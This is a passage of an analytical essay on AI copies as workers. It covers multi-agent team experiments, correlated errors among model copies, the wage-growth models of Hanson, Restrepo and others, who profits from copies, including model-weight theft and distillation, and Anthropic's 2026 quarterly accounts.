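Researchers can now test some of this, because a team of agents running on one model is a team of copies. The results depend heavily on the task. In the controlled experiments of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), agents that talked freely to each other did 9.2% better than a single agent at finding information on the web, where each could search in a different place. On planning tasks, where each step limits the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

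These experiments gave the team and the single agent the same total amount of computing, so each member of the team had less. That makes them a fair test of Clemmensen's preference for a single, more capable self, and the results support it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, describes a similar result for questions that require several steps of reasoning, on which single agents matched or beat several kinds of team with the same computing budget. An employer who can buy more computing might still prefer a team if the job is too big for one agent's working memory or has to be finished quickly.

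*Silo-Bench* (2026) measured how the losses grow with team size. It compared a single agent that had all the information with teams of 2 to 100 agents that divided the work and had to communicate. The loss is the share of the single agent's success rate that the team gives up. If one agent solves 80% of the problems and a pair solves 60%, the loss is a quarter. Pairs lost between 15% and 49%. On the harder tasks, teams of 50 lost between 80% and 100%.

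This is a severe test, since it makes little sense to split a problem among 50 workers if one could solve it alone. But it isolates the drawback Burkhead described, because the workers were clearly able to do the work.

Teams of agents also fail in ways that resemble his list. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a study by Cemri and colleagues that tested seven popular systems for running such teams on more than 200 tasks. The teams often did little better than a single agent. Some had vague job descriptions or no rule for when to stop. In others, agents failed to pass on information or worked from conflicting assumptions, and some accepted bad work or quit too early. Better instructions did not fully fix these problems. Burkhead had told McCluskey that he would have to specify the copies' jobs and organise them, and both turn out to be difficult even when the workers are software.

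Copies sometimes do better working separately. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared having a team review and refine answers with having copies work alone and keeping the best result. On a route-planning problem, the team's routes were about 5% longer with Google's Gemini and 7% longer with OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may well cooperate better. But *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found that coordination does more harm than good when a single agent is already good at the task, so better models may also benefit less from a team.

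### Copies make the same mistakes

Hanson's concession about diversity applies to more than creative work. People often ask for a second opinion because the second person may notice what the first one missed, which a copy of the first is less likely to do.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and compared their errors. Across four sets of questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.91, where 1 would mean the answers always erred together. For answers from two different models, the correlation was 0.37 to 0.60.

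We can work out what this does to a crowd. If errors are equally large on average and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, then averaging $n$ answers is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}$$

When $\rho$ is 0.9, ten copies are worth 1.10 independent estimates and a million are worth 1.11. Letting the models debate improved on a single agent by only 2% to 8%.

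The same study also tested more than 18,000 teams that mixed different models, and none did significantly better than the best team made up of a single model. Adding a weaker model brings variety but also more mistakes. Different models can also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

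Some of this overlap occurs because hard questions are hard for everyone. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tried to separate this effect from blind spots that copies share, using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have to work out what their teammates know. For two smaller models, difficulty and average accuracy explained how often three copies were all wrong. Three copies of Anthropic's more capable Opus 5.5 were all wrong 1.66 times as often as those factors predicted, so they shared blind spots specific to that model.

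For Bradbury's accountants, this means that if the original misunderstands a tax rule, 15,000 clients file returns with the same error. Fifteen thousand human accountants would make at least as many mistakes, but different ones, and some would notice their colleagues' errors. However, once somebody finds the copies' mistake, a single correction can fix every copy.

### Work that someone can check

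Shared mistakes do less damage if something catches them early. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* reports that agents working separately and unchecked amplified errors 17-fold. It attributes the differences between types of team to whether anything caught mistakes before they spread.

These teams avoided most of the losses in the experiments because their work could be divided and checked. A long proof consists of thousands of smaller results, and once somebody has stated one of them precisely, an agent can prove it without knowing how other agents are proving theirs. The proof checker then accepts or rejects each piece. Because the checker isn't a copy of the agents, it doesn't share their blind spots, and it keeps their common mistakes out of the proof, though these can still delay it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* found that agents working separately, with no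 one checking their work, amplified errors 17-fold.

Giving the copies different things to look at also helps. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* concludes that teams of agents are easiest to justify when their members really differ, for example in the models they run on or the sensors they read. By that standard, a thousand copies of one refinery engineer would be worth having if each watched a different refinery, but would add very little if they all watched the same one.

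Some of Exxon's work is easy to divide and check. Engineers can test a control program or check the stresses in a pipe against a standard, and a company could give thousands of such jobs to copies that never speak to each other. But when the company decides where to drill, it may not find out for years whether the well was worth the money, and if every manager who reviews a drilling plan is a copy of the geologist who wrote it, they will probably all approve it.

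## Do wages still fall when the whole economy is modelled?

On 14 July 2000, Billy Brown objected that Hanson had overlooked uploads' role as customers. A new upload "will want to spend his wages on something", Brown wrote, so copying raises demand as well as the supply of labour. He saw copying as a faster and perhaps cheaper kind of population growth, and ordinary population growth hadn't driven wages down.

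Hanson replied that "Fast population growth is what makes all the difference." Years later, in a passage that Econlib (2009) quotes, he wrote that wages have risen because economies have grown faster than anyone could produce well-trained people. If output grows by 3% a year and the workforce by 1%, output per worker rises. If factories could expand the workforce by 50% a year, output would have to grow just as fast to keep output per worker from falling.

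The next day Brown complained again that the 1994 essay dealt only with supply. Hanson referred him to a 1998 paper on economic growth and said that when you "fully include this effect, you still get the same result".

Hanson and Brown had argued about part of this in December 1999. Hanson had asked for scenarios in which cheap copying would not leave the typical copy near subsistence. Brown suggested that an economy of services and information might grow as fast as uploads reproduce, so demand for workers could keep up with supply. Hanson answered that demand is "irrelevant if the supply curve is flat". A flat supply curve means that each additional worker costs the same. If that cost is $40,000 a year, customers can hire twice as many workers and still pay $40,000 for each. Hanson thought that however fast the economy grew, it could put enough of its output into computer factories for the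 supply of workers to keep up with demand.

That answers Brown only if the supply curve is flat, which the essay had largely assumed. In the growth paper, Hanson worked out what investors would pay for a machine worker and where everyone's income would go.

### The 1998 growth model

Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced the paper to the list on 30 September. The paper itself, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a textbook equation for the output of an economy:

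$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha} K^{\beta} M^{\gamma}$$

$Y$ is output, $A$ is the general level of technology, $L$ is labour, $M$ is ordinary computers, and $K$ is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If $\alpha$ is 0.25, 1% more labour produces about 0.25% more output. The equation multiplies the inputs together, so more of one makes the others more valuable. Ordinary computers complement labour in this way.

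Intelligent machines enter in a different place. Hanson splits labour into

$$L = H + U$$

where $H$ is human labour and $U$ is labour by machines that can do the same work. The plus sign means that an employer doesn't care which of the two turns up.

The next equation contains the demand that Brown thought was missing:

$$Y = C + K' + P\,(M' + U')$$

$C$ is consumption, the primes mark yearly additions, and $P$ is the price of a computer. All income goes to consumption or new capital, so the model has no shortage of customers.

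Investors buy a computer only if its earnings cover both the interest on the money and the fall in the computer's price. Writing $g_P$ for the growth rate of the price, which is negative when computers get cheaper, the extra output from one more computer must be

$$Y_M = (I - g_P)\,P$$

where $I$ is the interest rate. Hanson lets computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 35% a year. If interest is 5%, a $100,000 machine therefore has to earn $40,000 a year.

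At first an intelligent machine costs far more than a person earns, so nobody builds one. During this period the wage is $\alpha Y/H$, which rises with output per person. Eventually computers become cheap enough that a machine working at the human wage would cover its cost. From then on, investors build machines until a computer adds as much to output as a worker does, so the wage falls with the price of computers. More demand would lead investors to build more machines, but it wouldn't raise the wage.

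Growth speeds up at the same time. The growth rate of output is

$$g_Y = \frac{g_A + \tilde\alpha\, g_H - \tilde\gamma\, g_P}{1 - \beta - \tilde\gamma}$$

Before machines replace people, $\tilde\alpha$ and $\tilde\gamma$ equal $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. Afterwards, $\tilde\alpha$ is zero and $\tilde\gamma$ is $\alpha + \gamma$, because factories can now make labour. Hanson chose what he considered conservative values: 0.25 for $\alpha$, 0.5 for $\beta$ and 0.02 for $\gamma$, with the population growing by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%. The table shows the resulting yearly growth rates.

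| | Before machines replace people | After |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 4.3% | 45% |
| Workforce, human and machine | 1.5% | 80% |
| Wage | 2.8% | −35% |

In the model, the economy goes from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months, so it grows about ten times as fast. Growth speeds up fivefold because falling computer prices affect 27% of the economy instead of 2%. It doubles again through reinvestment, because a richer economy can now buy more workers.

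The table also addresses Brown's 1999 suggestion. His information economy could grow ten times as fast as ours and wages would still fall, because the workforce would grow even faster, at 80% compared with 45% for the economy. The difference is the rate at which computers get cheaper.

### A bookkeeper and a rented machine

An example with invented numbers shows how this would look to an employee. A firm can hire a bookkeeper or rent a machine that does exactly the same job. The bookkeeper's pay starts at $50,000 and rises by 3% a year, because machines in other jobs are making the economy richer. The machine's rent starts at $400,000 and halves every two years.

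| Year | Machine's yearly rent | Bookkeeper's yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $200,000 | $53,000 |
| 4 | $100,000 | $56,300 |
| 6 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 8 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 10 | $12,500 | $12,500 |

The bookkeeper's pay rises every year until it peaks at about $59,000, halfway through the sixth year. Until then, the machine looks far too expensive. By year 8 she earns less than half her peak pay. If cheap bookkeeping attracts ten times as many clients, the firm rents more machines at $25,000 each, and her pay stays at $25,000.

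Real machines take over some jobs long before others, and Hanson's second version of the model allows for this. He lines up all jobs in order of how much better people are at them than computers. Computers do the jobs up to some border and people do the rest. If $a$ is the human advantage in the job at the border, then

$$g_{\text{wage}} = g_{Y_M} + g_a$$

A computer's earnings fall with its price, but $a$ rises as the border moves into jobs that people do better, which slows or reverses the fall in wages. If there is a limit to how much better people can be at anything, $a$ eventually stops rising and wages then fall with computer prices. Without such a limit, wages could rise indefinitely if $a$ rises fast enough.

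Hanson gives a case in which people's advantage is three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th. If output per person grew by 22% a year, computers could go from doing a quarter of all jobs to doing three-quarters in four years. Output per person would more than double. But computer prices would fall by three-quarters while $a$ tripled, so by the formula above, wages would fall by a quarter.

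Hanson later explained the same idea to engineers in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, comparing automation to a sea rising over a landscape of tasks. Each task that machines take over makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. When machines took over car assembly in the 1920s, pay rose for car designers but fell for saddle makers. Wages in general collapse only if the water reaches a wide plateau, where a small rise floods many jobs at once. Hanson expected a plateau because brain emulations would be about as good as people at almost everything. Trained AI models have much more uneven abilities, so they might take over jobs more gradually.

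### What has to be true for wages to fall

Hanson's result depends most obviously on the plus sign in $H + U$. Trammell and Korinek's (2023) survey of the later literature, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compares robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same skills as natives, wages return to their original level once the country has built enough equipment for everyone. If their skills differ, natives' total pay rises. So when people and machines are close but imperfect substitutes, and nothing else is scarce, a large influx of machines makes wages rise quickly.

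Scarce land makes it harder for wages to rise. If all technical progress goes into machines, wages rise only when the substitutability between machines and workers, on a scale where 1 means perfect substitution, is below the share of output that doesn't go to land. If land earns 5% of output, substitutability must be below 0.95.

Computer prices also have to keep falling. If they stopped falling when machines became competitive, the wage would stay at the cost of a machine, and Hanson's growth formula would still give 4.3% a year. Almost all of the rapid growth in his example comes from assuming that computers keep halving in price every two years.

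In *Discussion*, a comment on a later model, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give reasons to doubt Hanson's assumption that computer prices halve every two years. Microprocessors of a given quality got 48% cheaper each year from 1994 to 2004, but only 8% cheaper each year from 2008 to 2013. If prices fell by 8% a year, the economy in Hanson's model would grow by about 14% a year and wages would fall by 8%. But graphics chips have kept improving for longer, and better software can do the same job as cheaper hardware. Since the price of running a language model of fixed ability has recently dropped at least ninefold a year, Hanson's assumption looks modest for now.

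Machines can become competitive even if their prices never fall. Trammell and Korinek credit the 2001 revision of Hanson's *Economic growth given machine intelligence* with the observation that rising wages would eventually be enough. If the rent in the bookkeeping example stayed at $400,000 forever, the bookkeeper's pay would reach it in about 70 years.

Hanson did allow for scarce resources, in a mild form. His exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. He assumed this to keep growth steady. Trammell and Korinek treat the missing 0.23 as the share of an input that nobody can make more of, such as land, which leaves each new machine with less to work with. In a version without land, they find that the wage is proportional to

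$$A\,\theta^{-\alpha}$$

where $\theta$ is the number of robots that a unit of output can buy and $\alpha$ is now the share of other equipment. Cheap robots still hurt workers, because investors buy robots instead of the equipment that makes people productive. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and Hanson's other numbers, wages fall at 16% a year instead of 35%.

A resource that production can't do without would eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit is near. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and sunlight delivers energy to the earth more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

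Finally, the forecast of falling wages assumes that there is no important work only people can do. Hanson tried a variant in which customers insist on human service for some jobs, perhaps for status, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, a fifth of labour's old role, instead of dropping to zero. The economy then doubles every 27 months, and wages rise along with output. If people could change jobs instantly, his numbers imply that wages would halve over about two years while everyone crowded into the reserved jobs, and would then double every 28 months. This assumption is the weakest point in the forecast, because nobody knows how much people will pay for human service.

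### What the list made of it

List members mostly questioned what the model left out. Joe Jenkins asked why Hanson had assumed that machines would be slaves. Hanson said he had not, and that his results were the same either way, because investors only have to get their money back, whether they own the machine or lend it money to buy its own hardware. Jenkins also wondered whether people would tolerate thousands of copies of themselves, and suspected that some unforeseeable political reaction might stop the process. Hanson thought the first step was to work out what would happen without intervention, so that people could then discuss which interventions they wanted.

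Mike Lorrey took the paper to imply poverty for everyone, and objected that the average wage can fall without any human earning less. If half the workers are machines that earn nothing and half are people who earn $30,000, the average is $15,000. Hanson suggested that he read the paper before disagreeing with it. The results were consistent with humans doing all the consuming, or with humans consuming no more per head than the machines. Lorrey was right that an average over people and machines is a poor guide to what people earn. But in the model, a human who competes with a machine earns the same wage as the machine, so Lorrey's $30,000 would have to come from something other than wages, such as owning the machines.

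Doug Bailey asked why technology in the model improved at a fixed rate whatever happened to the economy. Hanson answered that he wanted to avoid being accused of having "cooked" his results. In a variation in the paper, people learn by doing, so a bigger economy improves its technology faster. Lowering human labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and lowering it to 0.24 leaves no steady growth rate. The variation is of little use for forecasting because its results change so much with the third decimal place of the exponent, and Hanson was sensible to stick to a fixed rate.

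Yudkowsky replied by raising the risk of war, predicting that growth as fast as Hanson described would probably end in the violent death of a significant fraction of mankind. He left aside his own objections and recommended the work of Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference abstract that already uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence", argues that automated military production would make a confrontation between equals unstable. Each side would feel pressure to start building first, and once both had rearmed, whoever struck first would have an advantage.

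Hanson had read Gubrud and corresponded with him at length. He answered that technology changes much faster now than a thousand years ago, and that it isn't clear that wars are worse. In any case, he couldn't see how a forecast of war contradicted a forecast of wages. Strictly speaking it doesn't, but the model depends on investors expecting their machines to survive and pay them back. They would build far fewer machines if they expected bombing or confiscation.

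Hanson had been more cautious a few months earlier. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) estimated from historical trends that the world might switch to much faster growth in about a century and a half. In a 2004 post headed *Robin Hanson*, someone on the Extropians' later chat list quoted his doubt that a single technology could "quickly knock the economy" into fast growth, and asked how this fitted his forecasts about uploads. The article in IEEE Spectrum contains an answer. Most inventions improve only a small sector, but wages are about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that replaces labour would affect every sector at once.

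### Restrepo's model of 2025

Pascual Restrepo of Yale, who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, took up the same question in a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers will be able to do every kind of work if they have enough computing power, and that the world's computing power will grow without limit. The amount of any kind of work $\omega$ that people and computers do is

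$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

where $L$ is human labour, $Q$ is computing power, and $\alpha$ is the amount of computing it takes to replace one person at that work. The plus sign has the same meaning as in Hanson's model.

Suppose an accountant can either prepare tax returns, which a computer could do with one unit of computing, or reassure anxious clients, which would take four. If a unit of computing earns $15,000 a year, she should see clients, because that frees four units for other uses. Her wage is then $60,000. In Restrepo's notation, workers with skill $s$ who compete with machines earn

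$$W(s) = A \times \text{CEU}(s)$$

where $A$ is what one more unit of computing adds to output and $\text{CEU}(s)$ is the computing it would take to do the hardest thing they can do.

Once the economy has settled into this pattern, the accountant earns $60,000 however rich the world becomes. If there are a million accountants like her and a million units of computing, people earn 80% of all income. If computing grows to a billion units, their share falls to 0.4%, though each still earns $60,000.

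Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up below their level before AGI. He imagines sending a group of workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce what they used to. If they earned less than that in the wider economy, moving them would raise total output, and a competitive economy would already have moved them. The proof covers workers as a group, so particular people can still lose.

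Wages fall towards zero in Hanson's model but level off in Restrepo's, although both treat machines as perfect substitutes for people. The models differ in $A$. In Hanson's, each new machine adds a little less to output than the last, whereas in Restrepo's, a unit of computing eventually adds as much when there are a billion units as when there are a million. Restrepo says his proof fails if production also needs some other scarce resource, because the workers in the zone would have to compete for it with the AI economy. If AI companies outbid them for farmland, the workers could be worse off than before. So the two economists disagree mainly about land and energy, and Restrepo thinks AI would help to supply more of both.

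He also describes two ways of getting there. If computing is plentiful and software is the obstacle, each job disappears as soon as a program can do it. People with the last skill that machines lack can earn a large premium, then suddenly lose it. If the software exists but computing is scarce, companies automate gradually and total wages rise throughout.

### Work that machines might leave alone

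Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or doing science. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, is supplementary, meaning that growth can continue without more of it. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, but companies may never use scarce computing power for some supplementary work. Fortune (2026) presented this as the claim that most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to bother replacing.

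In this model, supplementary work can provide a steady living, but its pay can't keep rising. A waiter keeps his job only because he earns less than the computing needed to replace him would cost. If customers bid his pay above that amount, the restaurant would switch to a machine.

Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing can replace everyone. Spectators watch athletes because they are human, so a faster robot is no substitute for a sprinter. As people get richer, they also spend a larger share of their money on services such as healthcare, education and entertainment, a shift that Restrepo's equations rule out. If customers want humans to provide those services, wages could keep rising with income, as in Hanson's variant with reserved jobs.

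They are more pessimistic about workers in general. Restrepo's proof compares full automation with an economy that has no computing, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose some of those gains. They also cite a study of computer vision, which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if automation costs halved every year. That may hold for specialised cameras in small shops, but the price of running language models has fallen much faster.

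Trammell and Korinek point out that motor vehicles took over most of the work of horses, yet spending on horses hasn't fallen to zero. Korinek expects people to stay in demand for childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. But once labour's share of income is small, most of the money to pay these workers must come from people who own capital. The economist Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), questions whether labour's share will go to zero, and notes that the argument involves many things, including how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. Hanson's model leaves out wear, which makes his machines too cheap but doesn't change whether wages rise or fall.

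### Steven Byrnes's trilemma

An argument by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shows why Brown and Hanson talked past each other. He argues that economists have good historical evidence for three beliefs: a growing population doesn't make labour worthless, because the extra workers find useful things to do; manufactured goods get cheaper as factories make more of them; and the world economy doesn't grow by anything like 100% a year. AGI would be a worker made in a factory, so economists would have to give up at least one of these beliefs.

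Brown argued from the first belief, and Hanson's flat supply curve rests on the second. Byrnes thinks that anyone who takes both seriously has to give up the third. Every new AI worker finds additional profitable work to do, which raises the demand for chips, and every new factory raises the supply. Demand and supply both keep growing, and the price of an AI worker at any moment depends on which has grown more.

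In Hanson's model, supply never lags behind demand, because he assumed that companies can produce machines instantly. But a chip factory takes years to build. While demand exceeds supply, an AI worker could earn far more than it costs to make, and people who do the same work could earn just as much. So Brown may be right while the shortage lasts. Byrnes himself expects supply to catch up, and guesses that an AI able to do everything people do would cost less than 10 cents an hour to run. He also expects growth well above 100% a year, compared with Hanson's deliberately cautious 45%.

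### American pay and productivity

In the United States, output per hour has recently grown by about 2% to 3% a year, close to its post-war average of a little over 2%. Workers' share of national income has declined since about 2000.

Productivity growth of 2% or 3% a year isn't evidence against Hanson, although it is nothing like the economy in the right-hand column of his table. He expected ordinary growth and rising wages until machines could undercut people across most of the economy. In year 4 of the bookkeeping example, a statistician would see rising pay and a machine that costs nearly twice as much as a person, and would see the same figures if the machine's cost were never going to fall to a person's.

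Hanson and Restrepo both expect the labour share to fall eventually, so its decline can't show which of them is right about wages. Restrepo's accountants kept their full pay while their share fell from 80% to 0.4%. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher rents or profits, and it began falling long before AI could do much office work.

There are also too few machines so far. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months, and at the same pace it would take seven more years to match the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers.

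Better evidence would come from a single occupation. If Hanson is right, pay in some line of work should fall towards the price of the machine that does it, while the amount of that work keeps growing. National averages would hide this for years, but they do show that the world economy hasn't started doubling every year or two. Hanson's 1998 paper cited his own projection from economic history, which put the most likely date for that change at around 2025.

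## Who would own the copies and collect the profits?

If machines take over most work, somebody other than the workers will receive the income. Hanson's wage forecast doesn't depend on who receives it. His "Corporate Uploads Take Over Premise" of July 2000 led him to conclude that if uploads became profitable to run substantially before most people could afford to become one, most of the first uploads would be corporate projects with a first-mover advantage in filling the available jobs.

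Hanson had explained this advantage in 1994. Early uploads would have lower costs and more experience, and customers would already know what they were getting. Suppose a scan costs $1 billion and the computer for each copy costs $30,000. A company that already has one uploaded lawyer can add a thousand more for $30 million. A rival that scans a different lawyer must pay $1.03 billion for the same number of copies, and its lawyer has never worked as an upload.

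He also argued that delay would make inequality worse, because computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime and the first uploads could then spread faster when they came. Anyone who wanted the gains widely shared should therefore prefer uploading to arrive early.

### Bradbury's doubts about the investment

Bradbury agreed that uploads would sell. He called them an ideal "killer app", since any company president would want copies of his best engineers, and he thought a $1 billion project wasn't unreasonable. But large projects often overrun, and he cited the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory that was heading several billion dollars over budget. He also thought investors would lose enthusiasm once they realised that uploads could make the investors' own decades of education obsolete.

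Fear of losing their careers is a weak reason for investors to stay out. If somebody else pays for the project, they lose their careers anyway and get no share of the profits. Similarly, a refusal by most uploads to copy themselves wouldn't keep wages up if the rest went ahead.

Bradbury's main objection was that a company would have too little time to earn back its money on copyloading if evoloading became possible soon afterward. He expected most people to feel more comfortable with evoloading because it is gradual. He compared the risk to Iridium, a satellite telephone company that he thought had failed because it misread its market, not because of its technology. If investors put $1 billion into copyloading and $10 billion into evoloading, he wrote, Hanson's premise would be false. He admitted that he had made up these numbers, and that some entrepreneurs might find backers anyway, because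 venture capitalists expect most of their projects to fail.

Hanson answered that he had already covered this by writing "substantially before" in his premise, and that Bradbury was again imagining a sudden fall in the cost of uploading. If the cost fell gradually, he said, there would be a period when only companies could afford uploads.

How long that period would have to last depends on the profit from each copy. Suppose an upload costs $1 billion to make, each copy costs $40,000 a year to run, and the company rents copies out at $45,000 a year to undercut employees who earn $50,000. A hundred thousand copies would earn back the $1 billion in two years. But if the project has only a one-in-five chance of working, investors will want $5 billion from a success, which would take the same copies ten years to earn. Bradbury would be right if evoloads arrived two or three years after copyloads.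 If evoloads took ten years, Hanson's companies would probably have enough time, because falling hardware prices would increase their profit on each copy every year.

### Does anyone have to own an upload?

Bradbury doubted that a company could treat a conscious upload as property. He wrote that many people would call it slavery, and that if the upload was a free agent, lawyers would first have to work out how it could hold a social security number and pay taxes. Hanson asked what would happen if the first upload was a cryonics patient, who is legally dead, and pointed out that most people didn't seem to accept that a machine could be conscious. Finney expected that people who oppose immigration because they fear for their jobs would find uploads far more threatening and would vote for restrictions.

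Investors could profit without owning the worker, though. In the 1994 essay, the copy belongs to no one and uses its wages to repay the loan that bought its brain. Hanson warned that treating uploads as property might be "especially unwise", because a segregated class of slaves would have more reason to revolt than uploads who live and work among everyone else.

Lending changes who gets the profit. If many lenders compete to finance copies, they will bid the interest down to what they could earn elsewhere. Any profit left after interest goes to whoever has something competitors lack, such as a better scanning method or a lawyer nobody else has uploaded.

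### How long would the profits last?

On 15 July Bradbury suggested that competition between copies would eliminate the profits from uploads. He compared uploads to the internet companies of the day, which gave products away to win customers, competed until their margins were close to zero, and then ran out of capital. He thought Amazon might be one of them.

Hanson thought this might take a while. If the first company had intellectual property that others couldn't easily copy, it could charge more than the cost of hardware and energy until competitors found substitutes. He added that the hope of such profits attracts many companies, so the average company makes no profit from trying to enter. If ten companies each spend $1 billion and only one succeeds, it has to earn $10 billion above its running costs for the ten together to break even. The list member "xgl" predicted that the company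 with the first upload would "make a killing". That could happen even if the typical investor in uploads did no better than an investor in supermarkets.

A company with an expensive first copy also has a pricing problem. If the first copy costs $F$, and the company rents out $n$ copies for $T$ years at a running cost of $r$ each, it breaks even at a yearly price of

$$p = r + \frac{F}{nT}$$

If the first copy costs $1 billion and the company rents out 100,000 copies for two years, each with a running cost of $30,000 a year, the price is $35,000 a year per copy. If a rival then spends $1 billion on an equally good upload, both companies have already spent their money, so either would rather rent out a copy at $31,000 than leave its computer idle. They undercut each other until the price is close to $30,000, and neither recovers its $1 billion.

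A company that foresees this may decide not to enter, leaving the first company free to charge what it likes. The market may therefore have one expensive seller or several that all lose money, unless the uploads differ enough for customers to pay extra for the one they prefer. An owner can also stay ahead by making a better upload before rivals catch up, but then it has to keep paying to make the first copy of each new upload.

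### Pirates, imitators and free releases

A pirate doesn't have to pay for a first copy. Hanson expected illicit copying to be a big problem for uploads, as it was for other software. Pirates who stole a single copy of someone might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. He thought uploads might therefore prefer physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct when someone breaks in, and might refuse to travel as data without strong encryption.

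A thief avoids $F$ but still has to pay $r$. When each copy needs a room full of computers, a thief can't hide many copies. If a copy costs $1 a year to run, as in Hanson's minimum-wage example, a thief could run a million copies for $1 million a year. Cheap hardware would make the legitimate business more profitable, but it would also make stolen copies more dangerous.

AI companies have the same problem with model weights, which are only a file. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sending them to approved researchers. Companies that keep their weights private can encrypt them, restrict which employees can access them, and limit how fast data leaves the servers. Limiting the speed works because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. At 10 megabits a second, a 2.8-terabyte file would take 26 days to transfer,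 which gives the company time to notice. None of these measures helps much against an insider who can change the limits.

Competitors can imitate a model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model has different weights and usually learns only part of what the original can do, but its developer avoids some of the research and data costs. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. A seller can ban suspicious accounts or hide the model's reasoning, but it can't withhold the answers from paying customers, so distillation is harder to prevent than theft.

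Other companies give their weights away, as Moonshot and Mistral did in November 2026. Anyone with enough GPUs can then sell the model's work, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. Mozilla estimates that open models are about four months behind the best private ones, which suggests that Hanson's temporary premium would last roughly that long. If a new model cost $1 billion and customers stopped buying it after four months, its owner would have to earn $250 million a month above running costs to break even. But customers also pay for reliability and support, and many keep using a model they know after a free one has caught up.

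### Anthropic's third quarter

Anthropic's accounts show how this works out for a company that keeps its weights private. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), which takes its figures from the company's November filing for a planned stock market listing. The table takes operating expenses from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), second-quarter computing costs from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and third-quarter computing costs from a ratio published by the investment research firm Sacra.

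| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| All operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Between the two quarters, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and computing costs by $4.3 billion, so each extra dollar of sales came with about 80 cents of extra computing. A company selling payroll software would spend almost nothing to serve another customer. Some of Anthropic's computing went on research and training, which are first-copy costs, and Sacra warns that the ratio doesn't give a profit margin on serving customers. The totals don't show how the $9.9 billion was split between running copies and making the next model.

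The operating loss makes the business look worse than it was. Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Excluding only the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of its convertible notes.

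OpenAI's accounts for 2025 look much worse. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts its revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, based on reporting by the journalist Ed Zitron that the *Financial Times* verified. Anthropic sold more in one quarter of 2026 than OpenAI did in all of 2025, although OpenAI had popularised chatbots in 2022. OpenAI's sales have presumably grown since, but the comparison suggests that being first matters less than Hanson expected. Unlike an early upload, which would get better with experience, an early model loses its customers when a better one appears.

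Price competition has had a modest effect so far. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or roughly 3.5% of what it sold. That is surprisingly little given that the price of a fixed level of ability falls at least ninefold a year, probably because customers keep moving to the newest models, where Anthropic has fewer rivals. Anthropic earns most of its revenue by charging for the amount of text its models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so customers in effect rent copies by the task.

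Much of the money goes to whoever owns the computers. Nearly half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft. Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, including $121 billion with Google's cloud business. Amazon, which Bradbury gave as an example of a company that might go under, is now also one of Anthropic's suppliers. Bradbury and Hanson expected competition to push the price of a copy's work down to the cost of its hardware, but didn't discuss what would happen if hardware were scarce. When chips are scarce, their owners can charge extra too, as Anthropic found when it had to rent at short notice.

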